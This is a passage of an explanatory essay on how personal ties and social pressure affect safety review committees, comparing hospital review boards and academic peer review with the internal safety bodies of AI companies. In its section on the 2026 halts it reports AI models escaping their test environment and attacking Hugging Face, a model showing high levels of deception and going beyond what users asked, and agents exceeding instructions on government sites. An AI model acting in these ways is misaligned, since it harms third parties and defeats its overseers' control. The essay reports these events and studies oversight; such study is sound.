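# Peer relationships and social pressure inside AI safety review committees

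## What a safety review committee decides

A safety review committee is a standing group that judges whether a project is safe enough to start, continue or be released to the public. Universities and hospitals have had such committees for decades, mainly to review research on people, animals and dangerous biological material. AI companies have more recently set up their own to review new models. Many of these committees draw most of their members from the institution whose projects they review, so the members know the people who submit the projects and will need their help later. There is a fair amount of evidence from medicine and academic science on how far those relationships change what members say and how they vote, but very little from AI companies.

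### One project, seven members

Suppose a company's committee has seven members. One of them, Ruth, has worked with Paul for six years. Paul's team wants to let an AI agent run unattended for a month with access to the company's code servers. Ruth reads the containment plan, notices that the agent could reach the passwords that keep it contained, and concludes that the project should stop.

Paul and Ruth's friendship can matter before the committee sees anything. Paul may show Ruth a draft, and everyone benefits if she points out a flaw and he fixes it. But if she suggests wording that draws less attention to the flaw, the committee will review a document that looks less worrying than the one she saw. Someone also has to decide whether a borderline project needs review at all, and it is convenient to ask a friend on the committee.

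Once Paul submits the plan, the chair assigns two members to read it closely, and the other five rely on their reports. Ruth is an obvious choice because she knows the field, which is also how she came to know Paul. The same conflict between expertise and independence occurs at institutional review boards (IRBs), the US committees that must approve research on human subjects. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of these boards for two hours each. One described a cardiologist who consulted for all the relevant companies and so could not review their studies, which left nobody on the board who understood the work.

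The choice of reviewer matters more when one reviewer can settle the case. The Common Rule, the US regulation on human-subjects research, lets the chair or an experienced member of a review board approve some minimal-risk studies alone, but only the full board may refuse one (Department of Health and Human Services, *UNOFFICIAL Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). A friendly reviewer can therefore approve such a study without a meeting, while a worried one has to take it to the full board.

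The committee then discusses the plan, and Paul may be in the room to present it. A co-chair told Klitzman that one such visit "was like a *locker room*", with the men chumming around. Ruth can state the flaw plainly, turn it into a question (has the team thought about passwords?) and accept a vague answer, or keep quiet. If she asks a mild question, the five members who only skimmed the plan can't tell whether the concern behind it is minor or serious.

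The effect of Ruth's vote depends on how the committee counts votes. Under the Common Rule, a study needs the approval of a majority of the members present, so with all seven in the room Paul would need four approvals. If the other six split three against three, Ruth's vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome. If she abstained, the project would fail just as if she had voted against it, because three approvals are not a majority of seven. On a committee that counts only the votes cast, her abstention would leave a tie. There is usually a softer option as well. An IRB may require changes instead of refusing, and a condition such as "monitor the agent closely" would let Ruth feel that she had acted while the project started on schedule.

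The committee's vote may not be final. When an IRB rejects a study, it must give the investigator written reasons and a chance to respond in person or in writing. It does not have to give reasons for an approval. Paul would read the reasons for a rejection, and he might recognise Ruth's phrasing. Officials of the institution may still stop a study that the IRB approved, but they may not approve one that it has not approved. At an AI company, an executive may be able to overrule both approvals and rejections, in which case it also matters whether the executive trusts Ruth or Paul more.

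### The committees that supply the evidence

The Common Rule requires IRBs to have at least five members, including at least one with no affiliation with the institution and no close relative there. A member with a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or personal stake that could sway their judgement of the project, may take part in the review only by supplying information the board asks for.

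Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), which are also local and made up largely of insiders, review laboratory work with engineered genetic material and other biological hazards. The work they review is the closest to what an AI company's committee reviews, since an accident could hurt people who never agreed to take part. Animal research committees decide whether experiments on animals may go ahead. In the US, any member can require the full committee to review a proposal, so their practice is relevant to how much one worried person can do.

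Grant panels score applications for research money, and journal referees advise editors on what to publish. Both seldom deal with safety, but they provide thousands of decisions to study, often with records of who reviewed whom and how the work later fared. Researchers can use these records to estimate whether a personal tie changes a score. Drug advisory panels are groups of outside experts who advise a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Their members commonly vote in public and by name, and the regulator does not have to follow the vote.

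OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above SAG, oversees safety decisions, and can delay a release. Anthropic and other developers have their own arrangements.

### Independence, and two ways to be wrong

A *halt vote* is a member's vote or recommendation to stop, delay or refuse a project. Ruth owes the committee a halt vote if her reading of the plan supports one. An *independent vote* follows the member's own reading of the evidence, not the reaction they expect from others. A *withheld objection* is a concern that a member holds but neither voices nor votes on. If Ruth has a concern about the project but approves it because she dreads her next lunch with Paul, her vote is not independent and she has a withheld objection.

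The committee can make two errors. It can let an unsafe project go on (a *missed halt*) or stop a safe one (a *false halt*). A withheld objection makes a missed halt more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since another member may spot the same flaw or Ruth may have misread the plan. Relationships can produce false halts too. Klitzman found that board members may try to help colleagues or hold back competitors. He doubted that these effects cancel out, because a given board may lean one way at a given time. Even if the leanings do balance on average, the errors remain. A committee that approves its friends' unsafe projects and blocks its rivals' safe ones makes both errors while keeping a normal approval rate.

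A committee needs both independence and expertise, which are easy to confuse. Ruth is the best-qualified reader of Paul's plan and the person least free to judge it. A retired schoolteacher on the same committee might owe nobody anything but fail to see the problem with the passwords. A rule that strengthens one quality can weaken the other, as the board with the missing cardiologist discovered. Independence also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because seven members can each read the evidence honestly and all miss the same thing.

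Counting refusals is a poor way to find out whether a committee is independent. A member who votes against every project contributes no information, because the vote would be the same whatever the plan contained. Another member might block a project because a rival proposed it. A better check would keep the plan the same and change the name on it. If Ruth would reject the plan from a stranger but approve it from Paul, her relationship with Paul partly explains her decision.

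That check also exposes a gap in the definition, because friendship can bias a member's judgment of the plan itself. Ruth may read Paul's containment plan, remember how careful he has always been, and sincerely conclude that it will hold. She then votes as she believes and withholds nothing, so her vote counts as independent, even though she would have judged a stranger's plan more harshly. Excusing her from the case might help, but encouraging her to speak up would not, since she has already said what she thinks.

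### Three pressures, and honest persuasion

An *existing tie* is affection, loyalty, a shared history or an old grudge. It can influence a member's vote even when the vote has no consequences for that member. Ruth might still find it hard to end Paul's last project even if he retired the day after the vote and never learned the result. The co-chair who told Klitzman "We are all part of the same club" was describing this kind of tie, and wondered how much it affected the board's ability to protect research subjects.

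*Expected future dealings* can put pressure on a reviewer even when she hardly knows the other person. Suppose Paul is a stranger to Ruth, but his team controls the computers she needs next quarter, or he will sit on the committee when her own project comes up. Even if he would do nothing spiteful, she can feel pressure if she expects him to know or guess how she voted and to be a little slower to help if she votes against him.

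With *fear of punishment*, the member expects someone with power over her to act against her because of her vote. That person may be an executive whom Paul has never met, who wants the project and also decides on promotions. One of Klitzman's interviewees described a resident, a doctor still in training, who sat on an IRB and told senior doctors in his own department what was wrong with their studies. The board warned him that the department might not like it and said he could recuse himself from the discussion and the vote, but he carried on. If he had recused himself, the board would have protected him by removing the only person raising the objections. The worry has surfaced more directly at OpenAI. In October 2026, after the company dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SAG and the SSC in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues were now afraid to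 speak.

The pressures often occur together, and the resident faced at least two of them. Distinguishing them is useful because they respond to different remedies. Concealing how each member voted could ease worries about future dealings and punishment, but it would not reduce the pressure Ruth feels from her affection for Paul.

Members can change their minds for good reasons. Suppose Paul uses a diagram to show the committee that the passwords in question open nothing outside a sealed test network, and Ruth withdraws her objection. The same diagram would have persuaded her if a stranger had shown it, and her vote now matches her private opinion. If she had given in to pressure, her vote would have changed but her opinion would not. One board kept a member in the room while it reviewed his own research group's study, which proposed to give a drug to healthy people and looked a little crazy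 at first glance. He explained the reasoning, but the board stayed tough and the discussion went against him. The interviewee who told Klitzman the story thought the member's presence had helped on balance.

The cases in between are harder. Ruth has watched Paul work for six years and has learned something true about whether he follows his own safety plans, and a committee would be foolish to ignore it. But a biased friend would also say "I trust him", and Ruth may not know whether she is biased. Klitzman concluded that the criterion for stepping aside should be how far knowing an investigator may affect the deliberations, and conceded that this judgement can be highly subjective.

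### What the records leave out

To measure these pressures directly, a researcher would need each member's private opinion before the discussion, each member's vote, a record of who depends on whom, and a way to learn afterwards whether the project was safe. Hardly any committee supplies all four. Klitzman relied on interviews and observed no meetings, so his findings show which pressures board members recognise but not how often those pressures change a vote. He expected observation to be difficult, since it might require consent from every member, investigator and funder involved. It is also harder to detect a wrongly halted project than a wrongly approved one, which may come to light when something goes wrong, because a project that never ran can rarely be shown to have been harmless.

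OpenAI does not appear to have published how any individual member of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) voted on any model. When it released o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) gave one finding for the whole group, reporting that the SAG had "determined" that neither model reached the High threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which the company requires safeguards before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* presented a graver finding, that the Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as something "we now believe". There may be no votes to publish, because the decision rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe no ballot and leave any final decision the group needs to its chair. It is less certain whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind or another developer has ever published an individual member's vote.

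Later that September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked of it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praised the result but objected that a private company had made the choice, in a "seemingly unilateral" decision. Jain's explanation concerns the model, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the SAG pressed for the halt, split over it or had any part in it.

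### When a finding carries over

Most of the measurements come from other kinds of committee, so each needs checking before anyone applies it to an AI company. Three tests are enough to decide whether most of them apply.

Committee members who share an employer with the people they review also see them at work, answer to the same executives and benefit from the same successes. Members of a drug panel work for other institutions, so a finding that they vote freely would be weak evidence that members of an internal committee do.

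Fear of punishment and worry about future dealings both depend on whether anyone can trace a vote to the member who cast it. IRB votes are partly traceable. In 2017 guidance on minutes, HHS and the FDA required IRBs to record who attended, how many members voted for, voted against and abstained, and a summary of any disputed issue. The guidance listed investigators and institutional officials among the people whom minutes should inform. The count doesn't include names, but with seven people in the room, one vote against and a paragraph about passwords could be enough for Paul to work out who dissented, and a unanimous vote reveals how everyone voted. One chair opened each meeting by reminding members to keep what happened there confidential, and then let members with conflicts of interest join the discussion.

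Whether a committee's decisions are binding may affect how willing its members are to object. If an executive can overrule the committee, a member may object more freely because someone else carries the responsibility. Or she may decide that advice nobody has to take isn't worth a quarrel with a colleague. Because the direction of the effect is hard to predict, results from advisory panels need particular care when applied to committees that make binding decisions, and vice versa.

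| Body | Shared employer? | Traceable votes? | Binding decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Mostly | Counts and attendance on record; names often guessable | A refusal binds; officials may still stop an approved study |
| IBC | Mostly | Depends on the minutes | Yes, for work that needs its approval |
| Animal research committee | Mostly | Depends on the minutes | A refusal binds |
| Grant panel | Usually not | Individual scores usually confidential | No, the funder decides |
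| Journal referees | Usually not | Editor knows; authors usually do not | No, the editor decides |
| Drug advisory panel | No | Commonly yes, by name | No, the regulator decides |
| OpenAI's SAG | Yes | Not by the public; unclear inside the company | No, company leadership decides |

No row matches the SAG on all three counts. IRBs, IBCs and animal research committees have similar relationships among the people involved, but their refusals are binding. Grant and drug panels are advisory, like the SAG, but most of their members work elsewhere.

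## Who sits on AI companies' safety bodies and who decides

At AI companies, the people who judge whether a project is safe often aren't the person who decides whether it continues. How freely these reviewers speak depends partly on who appointed them, when their terms end, whether anyone counts their votes and who can overrule them. OpenAI has published most of this information, Anthropic some of it, and Google and Microsoft little.

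### OpenAI's advisers and the executive they advise

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023. It described SAG as an advisory body that would draw on expertise from across the company and help leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. Version 2, from April 2025, keeps the group advisory and sets out its powers in Appendix B.

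In OpenAI's appendix, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The appendix has no rule about removing members early, so they have no stated protection against it. A member who wants a second year needs the goodwill of the executive whose launches she reviews, and leadership can respond to an unwelcome recommendation by appointing someone else when her term ends.

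The framework describes the members as OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. People at that level can probably speak bluntly with less risk than the resident on the hospital review board could. But they also need one another's staff, computing time and support, and some may have their own launches coming up.

SAG first reviews a model's Capabilities Report, which compiles automated test results. It then decides whether the model has crossed a High or Critical threshold in one of three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) or asks for a deeper investigation. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections performed and what risk remains. SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger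 ones or different conditions of release.

Those options do not include an outright recommendation to cancel the project, although demanding safeguards that would take a year to build could have the same effect. The framework also commits SAG to recommending steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible, since a narrow fix is better than a broad ban if both work, but it also gives anyone who opposes a halt a respectable argument for a weaker recommendation.

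Leadership makes the final decision on release and on whether to accept any remaining risk. It can also act without SAG's participation, and under the appendix SAG cannot "filibuster". Leadership can go ahead even if SAG fails to agree, whereas an IRB's failure to agree stops a study, at least temporarily.

SAG does have some firm powers. It decides doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model, approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen, and can demand more evidence before making a recommendation. OpenAI also commits to documenting SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material. Executives who overrule SAG therefore have to expect that colleagues may find out, and SAG's members have to expect the same when they recommend delaying a colleague's project.

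Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, urges OpenAI to end leadership's power to override SAG. That would make the group's advice harder to ignore, but leadership would still choose the members and the chair every year. An executive who could no longer overrule SAG would have more reason to appoint people who are unlikely to object. Leaving the decision with one identifiable person also has an advantage, because that person can't later blame a committee.

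Under Appendix B, the SSC can review leadership's decisions and require reports, but the board holds the power to reverse a decision. In a statement on its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee itself has the authority to delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit corporation, questioned that authority, writing that the SSC "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the right to halt a release. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any case in which the SSC used this authority. The committee also depends heavily on leadership for information, since it has to know that a problem exists before it can ask for a report on it.

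These rules may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), most of the framework dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for Appendix B. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 written to satisfy Californian and European law, still refers readers to that appendix. Under the companion document, SAG's recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a model's risks. The document also places the SSC on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, and makes the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight under the EU rules.

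### Anthropic's officer, chief executive and trust

Anthropic gives a single employee much of the work that OpenAI gives to SAG. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version in force in 2025, staff reported on whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate, and the officer and the chief executive made the final decision together. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision and the feedback behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees could also report breaches of the policy to the officer, and the policy protected them from retaliation.

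No committee voted at any of these stages. The policy does not appear to have provided for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, so a great deal depended on how the two got on. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who had written research papers with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, before they started the company. This arrangement protects more against fear of punishment than against the influence of existing ties. A co-founder has less to fear from a chief executive than an employee on a one-year appointment does, but he also has a longer shared history with him and, presumably, a larger stake in the company's success.

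The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors but has no say over individual releases. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic planned for the share of directors they elect to grow into a majority. If the trustees thought that Amodei and Kaplan were approving unsafe models, they could choose directors who would overrule or replace the two. That would take time, so the Trust is better suited to correcting a pattern of bad decisions than to stopping a single release. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

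Anthropic had also promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the revised policy, Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections. The Future of Life Institute wants the commitment restored.

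The change makes it harder and more personal for the people who review models to argue for stopping. While the promise stood, a worried employee only had to show that the model had reached the point at which the company had agreed to stop. Without the promise, she has to argue to her colleagues that the company should stop, and they can answer that a competitor won't.

### Google DeepMind's councils and Microsoft's joint board

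Google DeepMind has two internal councils. In 2025, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which the company said reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studied the risks of highly capable AI and recommended safety measures. Under Google's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as these councils review and approve the response plan when a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability.

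Approving a plan is a stronger power than giving advice, but Google does not appear to have published how it chooses the councils' members, how long they serve, whether they vote or who can overrule them. The known chairs are very senior, which could help a council prevail over a product team but could also make junior members hesitate to contradict the chair.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a Deployment Safety Board, with people from both companies, to approve OpenAI's most capable models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider release after it learned of the test. Microsoft at first disputed the account. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist*, also describes a test in India that did not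 go through the safety board. According to Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour meeting in which no executive had mentioned it.

If these accounts are right, the joint board had the power to refuse the test but couldn't use it because nobody brought the project to the board. The members' independence could have mattered only afterwards, when the board had to decide whether to object to a test that had already happened. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computers, so the OpenAI members had good reason to think about future dealings. There is no public evidence that they held back for that reason, and they may have thought a small test was harmless.

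| Body | Who chooses the members | Term | How it decides | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | Chief executive or delegate | One year, renewable | No vote described; the chair decides | Chief executive or delegate, then the board |
| OpenAI's SSC | Drawn from the OpenAI Foundation's board | Unclear | Unclear | The board |
| Anthropic's officer and chief executive (2025 rules) | The company | No fixed term stated | Joint decision | The board |
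| Google DeepMind's councils | Unclear | Unclear | Approve response plans; voting rules unclear | Unclear |
| Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft and OpenAI | Unclear | Joint approval | Unclear; a test reportedly bypassed it |

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI halted or slowed work on its models several times between July and September 2026. The first halt came after models under test broke out of their environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI suspended research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If so, the failure was an honest misjudgement and could have happened without anyone withholding an objection.

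On 7 August OpenAI slowed development of Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI said Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not "rule out" the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports a partial halt, with some Astra training and testing continuing under the strictest security rules while many other Astra workloads stayed paused. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run.

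OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and had released the model by the 11th. Siddiqui (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman was by then talking to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Later that month OpenAI again paused training its latest models. It did so hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Three days after that disclosure, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

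It is hard to tell from this who made the decisions. OpenAI's August announcement uses "we" throughout and names no deciding body. Under Appendix B, Altman or his delegate decides whether to release or withhold a model, which is a reason to think one of them made the decisions or at least agreed to them. That doesn't show what part SAG played.

The best clue is the delay of GPT-6.1, which *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. If so, at least some employees spoke up about a particular model and the company acted on it. However, the researchers may have had nothing to do with SAG. Jain's two complaints, deception and exceeding instructions, fall outside the three areas for which the framework sets capability thresholds, though they could have reached SAG as evidence of weak safeguards. Jain's safety department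 could also have stopped the model under its own standards.

The halts also don't show that an internal reviewer could have stopped a launch that the chief executive wanted. By September Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, so an employee who urged caution that month was agreeing with him. Lawmakers were also pressing for a slowdown, and Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House the day after the GPT-6.1 announcement. A halt that SAG recommended while leadership was eager to release would be more informative, but OpenAI has not disclosed one.

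One of the August rules takes the decision to halt away from committees. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Someone with a vague worry doesn't have to persuade anybody, because the rule puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue, which Appendix B does not do for releases. The people on call may still know whose experiment they are interrupting, and a friend of the experimenter could be quick to find the evidence conclusive. In September OpenAI went further and proposed making structured safety documents a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

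### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

SAG can only be as well informed as the reports it receives. The 2023 draft made OpenAI's Preparedness team responsible for compiling safety measures recommended by other teams into reports. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* story. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and reports the spokesperson's statement that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. The Next Web, which had based its article on that story, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment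 before publishing.

Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the Preparedness team since OpenAI hired him from Anthropic in February, moved to work on self-improving AI. Whether the new arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team depends partly on how the term is defined.

The change could make the assessors' work easier or harder. The Next Web gives the case for dispersal, which is that colleagues can file warnings with a central team and forget them, while an assessor who sits with the engineers sees problems early. But no single team now has the whole picture, and an assessor who spends every day with the engineers will find it harder to tell them that their model is unsafe.

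Much depends on who decides an assessor's pay and promotion. The Next Web reported that senior people in the teams that ship the product make those decisions. OpenAI says those leaders report to the head of safety, which would give them some protection against an angry product manager but would do less to counter loyalty to the engineers they work with. Neither account gives an example of an assessor who changed a finding after the reorganisation, so the effect on reports to SAG is unknown. Since November, OpenAI has also let in evaluators from four outside organisations, who could in principle notice if the internal reports became less critical.

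### The employees who spoke to Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use. Employees at more than one company felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some sources feared that executives would put profit before safety.

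An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to a recent model whose training the company had delayed to improve security, and objected to the internal-use proposal, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The objection is fair, because a committee that reviews only public releases would miss the risks of models used only inside the company. OpenAI's framework does cover some internal-only systems, if they are a large enough advance on earlier ones.

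The sources in the Axios report described debates inside the companies, so some people were evidently objecting openly. The report therefore doesn't prove that staff were withholding objections, although it came a month after the dismissed OpenAI researchers had written that former colleagues were afraid to speak. The sources may have gone to a reporter because they had objected internally and been overruled. There were about two dozen of them, some outside the companies, which is not enough to establish what share of the staff agreed with them. Mills does not report whether any of them sat on a safety body.

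By then it had become fairly safe to express general alarm. Mills quotes a public warning by Anthropic's alignment lead that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. The lead was quoting an essay by Amodei, the company's chief executive. It takes less courage to repeat the chief executive's worry about the industry than to tell a colleague that the model due out on Thursday should not be released.

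### Pressure on the wording of advice

Suppose that Ruth sits on a group like SAG and Paul's model comes up for release. She thinks the safeguards are too weak. The group doesn't vote, because the chair will decide what it recommends. Instead, the members argue about a sentence in the draft. Ruth wants "we are not confident that the safeguards are sufficient". Paul's manager suggests "we recommend further evaluation of the safeguards", and someone adds that the evaluation could run alongside a limited release. Each version sounds responsible, and Ruth might accept the last one to end the meeting on good terms. The chief executive would then read a recommendation to release the model with some extra testing, with no way of knowing that one member had wanted to stop the release.

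OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* records that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A committee that reports "we cannot rule it out" may therefore bring in the full set of safeguards, while one that reports "we have seen no evidence of it" may not, even though both statements could be true of the same test results. The cautious wording is also easier for a lone sceptic to defend, because she needs only to show that the tests leave room for doubt. Showing that the model has definitely crossed the threshold would take much stronger evidence.

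Social pressure can start before SAG's review, with the employees who write the Safeguards Report. The report should include any notable limitations of its information, and its writers have to decide which limitations are notable. If they leave out a weak test to avoid embarrassing colleagues on another team, every member of SAG could give honest, independent advice based on incomplete evidence.

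Many of these bodies advise a decision-maker, so personal pressure may change the wording of their advice more than it changes votes. Vote counts from IRBs and drug panels are therefore limited evidence about them. Studies of reviewers' scores and written comments may be a closer match for a group like SAG, since a reviewer can soften a judgement without reversing it. Vote counts are more relevant to bodies that approve or refuse, as Google DeepMind's councils may do. A researcher would need successive drafts of a recommendation to measure the effect at OpenAI directly.

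## Personal ties between reviewer and reviewed

Researchers have mostly measured the effect of personal ties in academic peer review, where scientists judge one another's grant applications, promotions and manuscripts.

### How a tie changes a judgement

Knowing Paul could affect how Ruth reads his containment plan. She likes him, so she may interpret ambiguous paragraphs in his favour. They may also share assumptions about what good work looks like. If both trained in a laboratory that controlled its AI agents by reading their logs, a plan built on log-reading will look sound to her, and just as sound if a stranger from that laboratory wrote it.

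She also knows things about Paul that others don't, such as whether he runs the checks he promises. Finally, she may see the flaw but hate to make his team lose six months of work.

Private knowledge can make Ruth's judgement more accurate, while liking Paul and sharing his assumptions can distort it without her noticing. Reluctance to hurt him doesn't change her opinion of the plan, but it makes her withhold her objection.

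Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, distinguish three possible causes of favour in peer review. The first is nepotism, meaning favour on grounds unrelated to the science. The second is vague criteria such as "significance", which reviewers can interpret to suit work like their own. The third is membership of the same "school of thought", a group of scientists who share theories and methods.

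They point out that the remedy depends on the cause. Removing an author's close associates might cure nepotism, but it would do little about favoritism from members of the same school of thought who have never met the author. Their list doesn't include reluctance to hurt the author's feelings, and none of the studies below measures it separately. Scores alone can't show whether a reviewer gave a high score out of pity or because they admired the work.

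### Favour towards people the committee knows

In 1995, 114 people applied to the Swedish Medical Research Council for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Five reviewers rated every applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4. The council refused to release the scores, but a court ruled that they were public documents. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, then compared the scores with each applicant's publications. Applicants affiliated with a committee member received 0.22 points more for competence than unaffiliated applicants of the same sex and productivity.

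An applicant without a tie would have needed a much longer publication list to make up the difference. Wennerås and Wold measured productivity by adding up the impact factors of the journals in which each applicant had published (a journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its papers receive in a year). On this measure, the tie was worth 67 points (confidence interval 29 to 105), while the average applicant had 40.

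The committee member with the tie had not scored the applicant, because the council's rules forbade it. Wennerås and Wold concluded that the supposedly neutral members had raised their scores for people connected to a colleague. If so, they did it out of courtesy to the colleague, or because of something the colleague had told them, at least as much as because they liked the applicant.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Only 12% of the women and 13% of the men had a tie, so the estimate depends on about 14 people. Applicants with ties also had better publication records on average. The analysis controlled for those records, but not for merits they don't show, such as skill at the laboratory bench. Sandström and Hällsten (2008) repeated the analysis with later applicants to the same competition and, as Teplitskiy and colleagues report, found a 15% bonus for those who shared an affiliation with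 a reviewer. The second sample makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance, but unmeasured merit could explain both.

Spain unintentionally created a better test from 2002 to 2006, when it promoted academics through national exams and ministry officials chose the seven members of each committee by drawing balls from a drum. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012, a draft of an article published in 2015) uses this lottery to compare candidates who had the same expected number of acquaintances on the committee but different actual numbers after the draw. Because the draw was random, hidden merit can't explain a difference in how those candidates fared.

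Zinovyeva and Bagues had data on 967 exams and almost 32,000 candidacies, about 11% of which succeeded. Spanish law required evaluators to step down if they had a close personal connection with a candidate, but hardly any did. Of 832 professors assigned by lottery to judge their own former doctoral students, 22 resigned. Many committees therefore had members who were judging close associates.

| Candidate's connection on the committee | Effect on the chance of promotion | Research record of those promoted, compared with others promoted |
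|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or co-author | 78% higher | Weaker, both before and after the exam |
| Colleague from the same university | 35% higher | Weaker, both before and after the exam |
| Weak tie, such as having sat on a thesis committee together | 19% higher | Stronger in the five years after the exam |
| Indirect tie, such as a shared co-author | None detected | Not applicable |

Zinovyeva and Bagues found that having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped a candidate about as much as scoring one standard deviation higher on every measure of research quality they could observe. Evaluators with strong research records favoured their associates as much as other evaluators did, so appointing more distinguished scientists would not have solved the problem.

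The last column of the table helps to explain why evaluators favour people they know. If they do so because they have noticed talent that others missed, those people should go on to do better than their publications so far would predict. This is roughly what happened with weak ties, most clearly in exams for associate professor, where the candidates were younger and had shorter records. Candidates promoted with the help of an adviser, a co-author or a colleague did worse than other successful candidates, both before and after promotion.

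Zinovyeva and Bagues mention a more charitable explanation, which is that close associates may have known that a candidate was unusually helpful to others, something a publication count would not show. They doubted that this could explain so large an advantage, and in the published article they still concluded that bias outweighs information when the evaluator is an adviser, colleague or co-author (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015).

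Ruth has worked with Paul for six years, so she is more like a co-author than like someone who once sat on a thesis committee with him. What she knows about him may be true and useful, but the Spanish results suggest that when ties are this close, affection or loyalty usually influences the verdict more than knowledge does.

### Favour between people who may never have met

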